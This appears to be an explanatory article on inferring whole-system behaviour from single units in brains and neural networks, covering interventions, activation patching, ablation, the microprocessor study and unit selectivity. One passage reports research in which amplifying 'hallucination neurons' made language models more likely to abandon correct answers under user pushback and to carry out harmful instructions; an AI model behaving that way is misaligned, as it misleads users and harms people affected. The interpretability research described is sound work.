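# Inferring whole-system behaviour from single neurons in brains and artificial networks

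## What does it mean to say that a neuron causes what the whole system does?

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many small parts that pass signals to one another. Researchers can record, silence or activate many of these parts one at a time, and they often use the results to draw conclusions about the whole, such as that a certain group of neurons makes a mouse turn left or makes a chatbot invent facts. Neuroscientists have reasoned this way since the early twentieth century, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the insides of artificial networks, borrowed much of the method. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trace this borrowing and identify two assumptions that tend to come with it. The first is that a neuron is responsible for some clearly bounded part of the behaviour, and the second is that what the neuron does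 is representative of what the network does. Both may be true in a given case, but recording a neuron is not enough to establish either.

### Units and whole-system properties

A unit is the smallest part under study, such as a neuron in a brain, an artificial neuron in a network, or a transistor in a chip. A biological neuron receives chemical signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. Some of these signals raise its voltage and others lower it. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre and triggers the release of chemical signals onto the next cells.

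An artificial neuron is a number that a computer works out by a simple rule. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard formula for a whole layer of neurons in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. For one neuron it comes to

a = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers arriving from earlier in the network, w is the neuron's list of incoming weights (one per number), and b is a fixed offset. The function σ is nonlinear; a common choice keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Its output, a, is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a × v to a running total that later layers take as input, where v is its list of outgoing weights. A layer is a set of such neurons that all receive the same input in parallel. Training sets all the weights. If v is zero, the neuron can be highly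 active without changing the network's output.

A whole-system property is something true of the system's overall behaviour, such as its accuracy, a choice it makes or a lasting tendency. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, mice reported whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. The pattern appeared on one side with probability 0.8 for a block of trials, then favoured the other side, and the mice learned to exploit this. The whole mouse, not any single neuron, chooses "left", but signals reflecting the mouse's estimate of the odds appeared in at least 20% to 30% of brain regions, from early visual areas to motor ones.

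One example in language models is hallucination, the tendency to produce plausible but false statements. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models for neurons whose activity separated hallucinated answers from correct ones, and found that fewer than one in a thousand were enough. In a model with 24 billion parameters, they correctly classified 81.0% of answers to trivia questions using about one neuron in 100,000, compared with 61.1% using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. But in one smaller model, the selected neurons did worse than random ones on questions about things that do not exist (43.1% against 50.6%).

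### Four different claims

"This neuron causes that behaviour" can mean any of the following.

- The unit carries information about the behaviour, so that someone who knows its activity can predict the behaviour better.
- Changing the unit changes the behaviour.
- The unit is necessary for the behaviour (without it, the behaviour fails) or sufficient for it (activity in the unit is enough).
- The unit's role explains how the system produces the behaviour.

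An imaginary animal with seven units shows how these differ. A light is on in half of all trials. Four relay units and a monitor unit are active exactly when the light is on, but the monitor unit has no outgoing connections. A tonic unit is always active. The motor unit fires only when the tonic unit is active, with probability 0.1 plus 0.2 for each active relay unit. The animal turns left whenever the motor unit fires, so it turns left on 90% of lit trials and 10% of dark ones.

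| Unit | Chance of a turn when the unit is active / inactive | Chance with light on, unit silenced | Chance with light off, unit driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One relay | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Motor | 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tonic | 0.5 / never inactive | 0 | 0.1 |

The monitor predicts turning exactly as well as a relay does, but changing the monitor has no effect on turning. Changing a relay raises or lowers the probability of turning by 0.2. If the behaviour is defined as "turning on most trials", however, a relay is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The animal still turns on most lit trials without the relay, and driving one relay in the dark produces a turn less than a third of the time.

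The motor unit is both necessary and sufficient, but knowing this explains almost nothing about why the animal turns when the light comes on. Its row in the table would look the same if a sound or a coin toss drove it. The explanation lies in the relays, their equal weights and the addition. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a cash register to draw a related distinction between what the machine does (it adds), the procedure it uses (carrying digits in decimal, or working in binary) and the hardware that carries the procedure out. Finding an indispensable piece of hardware doesn't show which procedure the machine uses.

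The tonic unit shows that a neuron can meet a later criterion on the list without meeting an earlier one. It is necessary for turning, but its activity never varies and so carries no information about whether the animal will turn. An experimenter who began by recording and then tested only the predictive units would discard it.

Besides using the selected hallucination neurons for prediction, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, drop a correct answer when the user objected, and carry out harmful instructions, although in some models these behaviours became less common at intermediate settings. This is good evidence for the second claim, about the selected neurons as a group. The statement that these neurons hold a general tendency to comply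 falls under the fourth claim, and it is an interpretation of the pattern across four benchmarks.

This problem seems to be common. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half to assert more than the evidence supports. The figure comes from a pilot study and depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use without causal meaning.

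### Observing and intervening

The gap between the first claim and the second is the gap between observation and intervention. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality* (2025), which applies the idea to brain activity and behaviour, spells out the formal version: write down an equation for every variable in the system, replace the equation for X with a constant, and leave all the other equations alone. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it is then generally the case that

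P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x))

The left side is the distribution of Y when X happens to equal x, and the right side is the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x. In the table above, the first column of numbers corresponds to the left side and the other two to the right.

The simplest reason the two sides differ is confounding, where a common cause drives both variables. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives about the smallest possible example, a variable U that X and Y both copy. Someone who observes X knows Y with certainty, but setting X does not change Y. The monitor unit has the same structure, with the light in the place of U.

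Real confounders are harder to spot. In mice, one candidate is the animal's own movement. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) used recordings of more than 50,000 cells to predict neurons' activity from video of mice making decisions. They found movement-related signals whose strength differed between brain areas. If a mouse tends to twitch before choosing left, a neuron that tracks the twitch will look like a neuron for choosing left. Joshi and colleagues note that in a language model, activity at one layer may predict a refusal only because an earlier layer represents another concept that affects both the activity and the refusal.

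Could cleverer statistics on recordings get around this? Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, consider a method that economists use, called instrumental variables. For a stimulus s, recorded activity r and behaviour b, the estimated effect of r on b is

Cov(s, b) / Cov(s, r)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The formula works if the stimulus affects the behaviour only through the recorded activity. Jones and Kording's objection is that experimenters record a tiny share of all neurons, so the stimulus nearly always has other routes, and the estimate can then be off by any amount. The imaginary animal bears them out. For a relay the formula gives 0.8, when the true effect is 0.2. For the monitor it also gives 0.8, when the true effect is zero.

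Several causal models can fit the same observations perfectly and still predict different results from an intervention, so more data of the same kind would not show which model is right. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) discusses this problem and names the scarcity of interventional data as one of the field's two main challenges, along with the difficulty of finding the right variables to reason about.

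### Ablation, interchange, and what they show about necessity and sufficiency

Ablation, which neuroscientists also call lesioning, removes a unit or fixes its activity at an uninformative value. In an artificial network, that value is usually zero or the unit's average activity over many inputs. *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* lists several genetic tools for silencing neurons in fruit flies, including a toxin that stops chosen neurons from releasing their chemical signals. It also lists light-sensitive channels that activate neurons.

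An interchange intervention, which interpretability researchers more often call activation patching, replaces part of a network's internal state on one input with its state on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component with the saved values, and checks how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris. The swap changes only what differs between the two sentences, whereas ablating the component would remove everything it carries, including the fact that the sentence is in English. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports another argument for swapping, that replacing activations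 with zeros or averages pushes a network into states too far from any it could actually reach.

The usual test of necessity, silencing a unit, can disagree with the usual test of sufficiency, driving it, though people tend to assume the two will agree. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a pair of toy circuits. Suppose a component C responds when A *or* B is active, and normally both are. Silencing either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who only silences units will miss both, although either is sufficient. Now suppose C needs A *and* B. Silencing either one breaks the behaviour, but driving either one alone does nothing, so an experimenter who only drives units will miss both.

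In practice, researchers also use these words loosely. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* describes an experiment in which electrically stimulating one auditory area in monkeys, but not a neighbouring one, biased the animals' judgements towards the choice that matched the sound frequency the stimulated site responds to most strongly. The review classes this as "sufficiency". Making a choice more likely supports the second claim, that changing the unit changes the behaviour, but doesn't show that the stimulated cells are enough to produce the choice.

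Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard for necessity. They call a component necessary in a particular case if the output for that input would have been different without it. An average over many prompts can't establish this. The standard is nearly impossible to meet in a brain, because no trial happens twice. It is easier to meet in an artificial network, where experimenters can run the same prompt again, but they still have to decide what to hold fixed, because later neurons will respond to the component's removal.

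Evidence of both necessity and sufficiency would still not prove the fourth claim. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* identifies a logical error in inferring control from the effects of manipulation. Manipulating a circuit that controls aggression will alter aggressive behaviour, but so might manipulating one that affects pain, arousal or vision. Besides correlation, necessity and sufficiency, Jones and Kording would require what they call exclusion, meaning that the same activity is absent from parallel pathways. They regard experiments that meet all four conditions as beautiful, rare and generally not feasible in mammals.

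### Features and superposition

The individual neuron may be the wrong thing to look at. A feature is a property of the input or the task that a network represents, often as a direction across many neurons, meaning a particular pattern of more activity in some and less in others. To measure how strongly a feature is present, one multiplies each neuron's activity by its share in the pattern and adds up the results. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature affects the related behaviour. They caution that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests, for instance, may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

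In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. For example, two neurons whose activity can be positive or negative could represent three features at equal angles around a circle: A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). Activity of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean B or C. Silencing that neuron would erase A and weaken B and C, so the damage to behaviour would not identify any one feature.

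Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in language models, and superposition would explain them. But Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because such neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Why the step from unit to whole is difficult

There are three difficulties in moving from a fact about a unit to a causal claim about the system. One is that units interact. What a unit contributes depends on what the others are doing, as in the circuit where A and B can stand in for each other, and an intervention on one unit usually affects others. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* starts from the fact that cortical neurons sit in dense local networks, so silencing one group may alter the activity of others, and a change in behaviour may come from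 the silencing itself or from those side effects.

Many unit-level states can also give the same system-level state. When any of the six possible pairs of the imaginary animal's four relays is silenced while the light is on, the animal turns in half of the trials. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* makes the corresponding point about experience, which does not seem to change when individual neurons die, presumably because enough others still function. It may therefore be more accurate to say that "two relays" matter than to name a particular pair. Research on causal abstraction tests whether such coarser descriptions are causally correct.

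The last difficulty is that units are parts of the systems they are said to affect. This is easy to miss with the imaginary animal, because its turn happens in the muscles, outside the seven units. A network's accuracy is not separate from its units in this way. It summarises what the output neurons do over many inputs, so a change in one of those neurons is part of the change in accuracy and does not cause it in the way that a switch turns on a light.

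## What do the standard methods find in a machine whose workings are known?

It is hard to check a method's conclusions about a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) considered how biologists would approach a problem with a known solution, a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts. He imagined them removing parts from working radios, one at a time. A postdoc finds a wire without which the music stops, traces it to a long extendable metal object, and names the object the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere then shows that the radio can play without it but needs a graphite object instead. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. Even a complete catalogue of such findings wouldn't help if the fault were a badly tuned part, because that part would look normal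 and have the right connections. Lazebnik thought an engineer could fix the radio because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for circuits.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the kind of test Lazebnik had imagined, on a more complicated machine, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this processor, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version.

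### The chip as a laboratory animal

The Visual6502 team had dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. Knowing the wiring made it possible to simulate the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, accurately enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and simulated ten seconds of each.

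Engineers already know how the processor works, and a good method should lead towards their explanation. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and fetches the next. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which store eight bits each. The unit that does arithmetic contains an adder, which is made of one-bit adders. These are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

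The chip should also be easier to understand than a brain. It has only one type of transistor and far fewer modules, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can record or change any part of the simulation. Jonas and Kording therefore argue that a method should work on a processor before anyone trusts it on a brain.

### The wiring and the lesions

*Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), an earlier paper by Jonas and Kording, applied an algorithm for finding cell types in brain wiring to the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. The algorithm sorted the transistors into groups that a chip designer would recognise. One group contained transistors that store a bit in step with the clock, and two others mostly contained inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. The paper presents this as evidence that the method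 works. In 2017, Jonas and Kording called the same result "superficially impressive", because the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the groups don't come close to explaining how the chip computes. The two assessments are compatible, because the groups are real but contain no trace of the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

They then lesioned every transistor, one at a time, by forcing its input high so that it stayed on. They counted a lesion as disabling a game if the processor failed to draw the game's first frame.

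| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so there is a small error somewhere.)

Some of the 186 transistors, when stuck on one at a time, stop Donkey Kong from starting but not the other two games. The chip's transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that any program can use. None is specialised for a game, so it would be natural but wrong to call these "Donkey Kong transistors".

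A part with a general function can easily look specialised. Suppose the chip adds binary numbers column by column, and a fault in one transistor stops the fourth column from passing on its carry. The sum 3 + 4 still comes to 7, because that column has nothing to carry. But 12 + 7 comes to 3 instead of 19. If Pitfall does only sums that don't need this carry while starting up, and Donkey Kong does one that does, the fault will stop only Donkey Kong. The transistor has the same job in both games, and a later level of Pitfall might well depend on it.

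The lesion experiment tests a very coarse behaviour. Starting a game involves a long series of different operations, and a single faulty one can stop it. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation at every step. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since behaviours that use only one function of the brain are extremely hard to find.

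*Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022) studied the same chip but measured how disturbing one transistor affects the other transistors, rather than the game. The two influential transistors it illustrates had similar effects in all three games, as one would expect of parts with a general function. Even at this fine level, however, a transistor's causal effect depends on when it is disturbed. One of the two transistors can influence the chip's clock, and disturbing it at one moment changed many others, while disturbing it at two earlier moments changed few or almost none.

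The lesion counts may also misidentify which transistors the games need. A transistor stuck on can hold a wire at the wrong voltage, and this false signal may make a game fail even if the game doesn't need the transistor's normal function. Some of the 1,565 transistors whose lesions seemed harmless may have others that can replace them, which only combined lesions would reveal.

### The recordings

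The remaining methods used recordings of the undamaged chip. Transistors don't produce spikes, so Jonas and Kording counted each transition from off to on as a spike.

Jonas and Kording first compared each transistor's recent rate of switching with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clear peak. But none of the five they show is directly related to the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game, which would be a confounder if the stage affects both what is on the screen and what the processor is doing.

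Next they examined 64 transistors together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were only very weakly correlated, which might suggest that the transistors operate independently. But a shuffled version of the data, which broke up any coordination, gave badly wrong predictions of how many would switch at once. This can happen because small correlations add up. If n units vary equally and have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their total activity is

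1 + (n − 1)ρ

times what it would be if they were independent. For 64 units and a correlation of just 0.05, it is about four times as large. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in brains, and often hope that it will tell them how neurons interact. The chip's transistors interact in very simple ways and still produce it.

Brain scanners and some electrodes measure the combined activity of a region, so Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over patches of the chip. The power of the averaged signals fell with frequency roughly as it does in brains. Some researchers interpret this pattern as a sign that a system keeps itself at the boundary between two kinds of dynamics. Each region also had its own rhythms, which neuroscientists might take as a clue to how regions communicate. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the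 computation and reveal little about where information goes.

Granger causality is a test of whether the past of one signal, X, helps to predict another, Y. It compares two models:

Y(t) = Σ aₖ Y(t − k) + e(t)

Y(t) = Σ cₖ Y(t − k) + Σ bₖ X(t − k) + u(t)

The first predicts Y from its own past values and the second adds past values of X, where k is the number of steps back in time. If the errors u are reliably smaller than the errors e, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. Jonas and Kording applied a version that also accounts for the other regions' past values.

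The method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about recent results. But in Donkey Kong it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Someone without the chip's design could not have told which links were correct.

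Five regions are too few to show how often the method goes wrong, but Wang and Kording tested it on individual transistors. They identified the true links by perturbing every transistor that had a distinct pattern of activity and checking which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causally linked. They then used several methods to rank the pairs from recordings alone, and scored each ranking by average precision, roughly the proportion of true links among the highest-ranked pairs. Random guessing would score less than 0.01 in that stretch.

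| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained neural network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Granger causality was hardly better than plain correlation. On Donkey Kong, it had a 0.81 chance of ranking a random true link above a random false one. This is another common measure, but true links are so rare that a method can score well on it even if most of the links it reports are false.

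The neural network learned from known links in one half of the chip and was tested on the other half. It also did well on two games that were not in its training data. However, it needed many causal links that Wang and Kording had already established by intervention, and nobody has comparable data for most brains.

The last method, dimensionality reduction, summarises the activity of all the transistors with a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording used a version that approximates the table of recorded activity as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. They extracted six signals from the activity recorded while the chip ran Space Invaders and compared them with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two of the six corresponded to phases of the clock, and another to the signal that switches the processor between reading and writing memory.

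This is probably the best result in the study, because these variables matter to the chip. But Jonas and Kording chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and they present the clearest matches out of 150 comparisons. Learning that a processor has a clock and uses memory also doesn't reveal what it does with the memory's contents. In a 2016 interview with *The Atlantic*, quoted in New Savanna (2019), Jonas called what they extracted "so incredibly superficial" and said that such a data set would cost millions of dollars in the real world.

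### Objections and later responses

Jonas and Kording agree that brains differ from processors. Brains are analogue and noisy, they do far more in parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that brains, like processors, have modules, rhythms and a few connections that matter much more than the rest, so they see little reason to expect these methods to work better on brains.

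This reply is more convincing for the lesion results than for the recordings. The lesion counts probably don't carry over to large brains. Forcing a single transistor on stopped all three games in 44% of cases, whereas single neurons are rarely vital except in simpler animals such as worms and flies, and a damaged brain can reorganise itself. Tuning, rhythms and weak correlations, however, all appeared in the chip, where they explained very little, so finding them in a brain doesn't by itself show that they explain much there. A study of one chip can't establish how often such findings mislead neuroscientists.

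The choice of behaviours is another weakness. The processor only started the games up, and nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and the hardware for the controls had not been reconstructed. Jonas and Kording answer that playing would have added only a joystick and a few switches, but they concede that dimensionality reduction could not have picked up functions that the chip never used. Simpler, custom-written programs might separate one computation from another, although Jonas and Kording point out that nobody can yet do the equivalent with an animal. They therefore tested the ordinary, "naïve" use of these methods, and a cleverer experiment might have revealed more.

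They also accept that they used classic methods and that newer ones might provide some additional insight. Wang and Kording's neural network supports this, since it found true links much more reliably. But a list of which transistors affect which others still doesn't identify any group of them as an adder.

Later authors have drawn different lessons from the chip study. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends that tinnitus researchers test their own tools on fully known systems. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, cite the study as a sobering example and use ten systems with agreed explanations to test measures of whether an explanation is valid. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that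 success would be a summary of the computation that is both faithful and economical. A complete simulation would not qualify, however accurate, and Jonas and Kording, who had one from the start, did not count it as understanding either.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. Jonas and Kording partly agree, saying they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. With a brain, somebody has to guess what to search for, and the number of possible models is enormous. They think guessing and testing may eventually succeed if the brain is simple, but may never converge if it isn't.

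## Does what a neuron responds to show what it contributes?

Some of the chip's transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of a pixel they had no direct relation to. Neuroscientists have still often started from tuning, partly because for a long time they could record only a few neurons at once. This approach led to the Nobel-winning discovery that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. But Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that clearly tuned cells are relatively uncommon, and that neurons with ambiguous tuning often carry a lot of information about the task. The neurons with the clearest responses may therefore not be the ones that behaviour depends on.

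### Measuring selectivity

A unit's selectivity is how strongly its activity differs between kinds of input or behaviour. For artificial networks that sort images into classes, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the unit's average activity is the same for every class, and a score of 1 means only one class activates it. A unit that carries a little information about every class scores low, so Morcos and colleagues repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty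 about the class.

It can be hard to work out even what a unit responds to. One popular technique is to generate the image that activates the unit most. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random noise. For this unit, the technique may produce a plain grey square, because uniform grey is the single most probable noise image, even though almost every real sample of noise looks like television static.

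But suppose an experimenter has measured every response perfectly. In the following network, the stimulus s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and n is noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

x₃ = s

The output is the sign of x₁ − x₂. The noise cancels, so the output always matches the stimulus.

| Unit | Correlation with the stimulus | Accuracy when the unit is set to zero |
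|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.32 | 50% |
| x₂ | 0 | 63% |
| x₃ | 1 | 100% |

(The table uses correlation because the selectivity index assumes that activity is never negative. For x₃ the two averages are +1 and −1, and the formula would divide by zero.)

Like the imaginary animal's monitor unit, x₃ tracks the stimulus perfectly but has no outgoing connections. x₂ carries no information about the stimulus, but the network needs it to remove the noise from x₁. Without x₂, the output is the sign of s + n, which is right only when the noise doesn't outweigh the stimulus, about 63% of the time.

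Analysing all the units together doesn't necessarily help. A linear decoder predicts the stimulus from a weighted sum of the recorded activities. Here it could use x₃, x₁ − x₂, or a mixture of the two. Fitting methods commonly favour small weights. The smallest weights that predict s perfectly are 1/3 for x₁, −1/3 for x₂ and 2/3 for x₃, so the useless unit, x₃, gets the largest weight.

### Ablating selective units in image classifiers

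Morcos and colleagues tested how common the mismatch is in networks that were not built to demonstrate it. They trained three networks: one on handwritten digits, one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and one on the much larger ImageNet collection. The two photograph networks were convolutional, meaning that each unit is a small filter applied at every position in the image. The team fixed one unit's activity at zero, measured how much the network's error grew on images it had not trained on, and repeated this for the other units.

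If more selective units mattered more, removing them would do more damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the others. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results throughout. Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Depth may also have exaggerated the overall correlation, because selectivity rose towards the later layers while the damage from removing units fell.

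Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales units' activity during training. The networks trained with it withstood ablation better, and their units were less selective. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, though they said this needed more work.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) objected that overall accuracy does not show what selective units do. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. The overall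 figure barely changes because it is an average over all 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

The worst-affected of 365 classes will always show some damage, so this result needs a comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found that removing single units did more concentrated damage. They also removed several units at a time, choosing those whose removal hurt a given class most. Removing five lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

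More selective units tended to cause a larger worst-case loss, but Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, found a correlation of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, though many were unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, add that the class affected is not always the one the unit prefers. Still, the preferences are informative. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each unit's selectivity for every class, and it correctly identified the worst-hit class for 38% of units in networks it had not been trained on.

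The two ablation studies are compatible because they measured different whole-system properties. A bed unit helps the network recognise bedrooms but contributes almost nothing to average accuracy over 365 kinds of place. Selectivity seems to be a fair guide to which classes a unit might affect, but a poor guide to how much it matters overall. The sizes of a unit's weights are often a better guide to its overall importance. Barrett and colleagues name the sum of the weights' absolute values as one of the best predictors known, and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that a unit's incoming weights indicate its importance. In that study, some units mattered for most classes, others for particular classes, and others not at all.

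### Training networks to be more or less selective

Even with better measurements, ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units at all, because it only shows what happens when a unit is removed from a network that developed with it. Ablation can also miss an important property that several units share.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened on selectivity during training. A network normally learns by reducing a number called the loss, which measures its errors. They changed the loss to

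loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. When α is zero, training proceeds as usual.

In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Penalizing selectivity until it fell to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. With a stronger penalty, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Accuracy began to suffer substantially only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20, almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at the largest, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

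A network might avoid the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each network for the weighted sums of unit activity with the highest selectivity. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, so selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the highest selectivity of any weighted sum hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos also did not apply the penalty to the output layer, whose units must be selective for the network to name a class.

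These results are good evidence that image classifiers can work well with far less selectivity than they usually develop. They don't show that selective units contribute nothing in an ordinary network, because a network trained with a penalty on selectivity may solve the task in another way. The bed unit in Zhou and colleagues' network helped it recognise bedrooms, even if a differently trained network could have recognised them without such a unit.

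The value of selectivity may also depend on when and how researchers measure it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning during the first few passes through the training data. It also describes a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to fool them), while penalising it made them more robust to naturalistic disturbances.

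Early results for language were also mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. In another 2019 study they cite, removing a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracked whether a review was positive or negative, had no clear effect on performance. More recently, Gao and colleagues' experiments with hallucination neurons showed that a group of predictive neurons can have causal effects in a modern language model, but they didn't show that more predictive neurons contribute more.

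### Selective cells in a random network

A unit can also become selective by accident. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (Sederberg and Nemenman, 2019) models an experiment in which rodents judged whether a train of clicks or flashes was fast or slow. In earlier recordings from the animals' parietal cortex, some cells' activity differed between the two choices. These included both excitatory cells, which make other cells more likely to fire, and inhibitory cells, which make them less likely to fire. The straightforward interpretation was that cells with related preferences are linked by specific wiring.

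Sederberg and Nemenman instead simulated randomly connected cells, where any cell had a 20% chance of connecting to any other. Fast and slow pulses entered through the same input cells, and they adjusted the pulse strength so that the network's average activity was equal for both. The network was not trained. Even so, an average of 36% of excitatory cells and 35% of inhibitory cells were significantly selective for fast or slow pulses. The proportion varied widely across the 14 networks, from 14% to 82%.

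Each simulated cell was only weakly selective, as in the animals. A decoder that used the whole simulated population identified the pulse rate with 69% to 86% accuracy, compared with about 70% to 85% in the experiments. The simulation also reproduced a pattern that looks like purposeful wiring, in which inhibitory cells connected to 24% of the excitatory cells with the opposite preference and 18% of those with the same preference. Nobody had built in this difference, which arose because chance differences in the wiring helped to determine which cells became selective.

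The model shows that this kind of selectivity can arise without specialised wiring, though not that the rodents' cells became selective by chance. It also predicts that the set of selective cells will change with the details of the task. When the simulated task changed from distinguishing 8 and 16 pulses a second to distinguishing 10 and 20, an average of 22% of the cells gained or lost significant selectivity. Such a change would be hard to explain if the cells belonged to permanent "fast" and "slow" groups.

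The simulated network produced no behaviour for its cells to contribute to, because the decoder was an analysis tool outside the network. In an animal, accidental selectivity could still be useful if downstream neurons learned to use it. How much a selective cell contributed would then depend on how those neurons used its signal.

### What later stages do to a signal

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues examined this dependence in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024). They measured each unit's contribution by its Shapley value, the average effect on the output of adding that unit to every possible combination of the other units. A unit normally has a single Shapley value, but they calculated one for each moment so that they could compare the unit's changing contribution with its changing activity.

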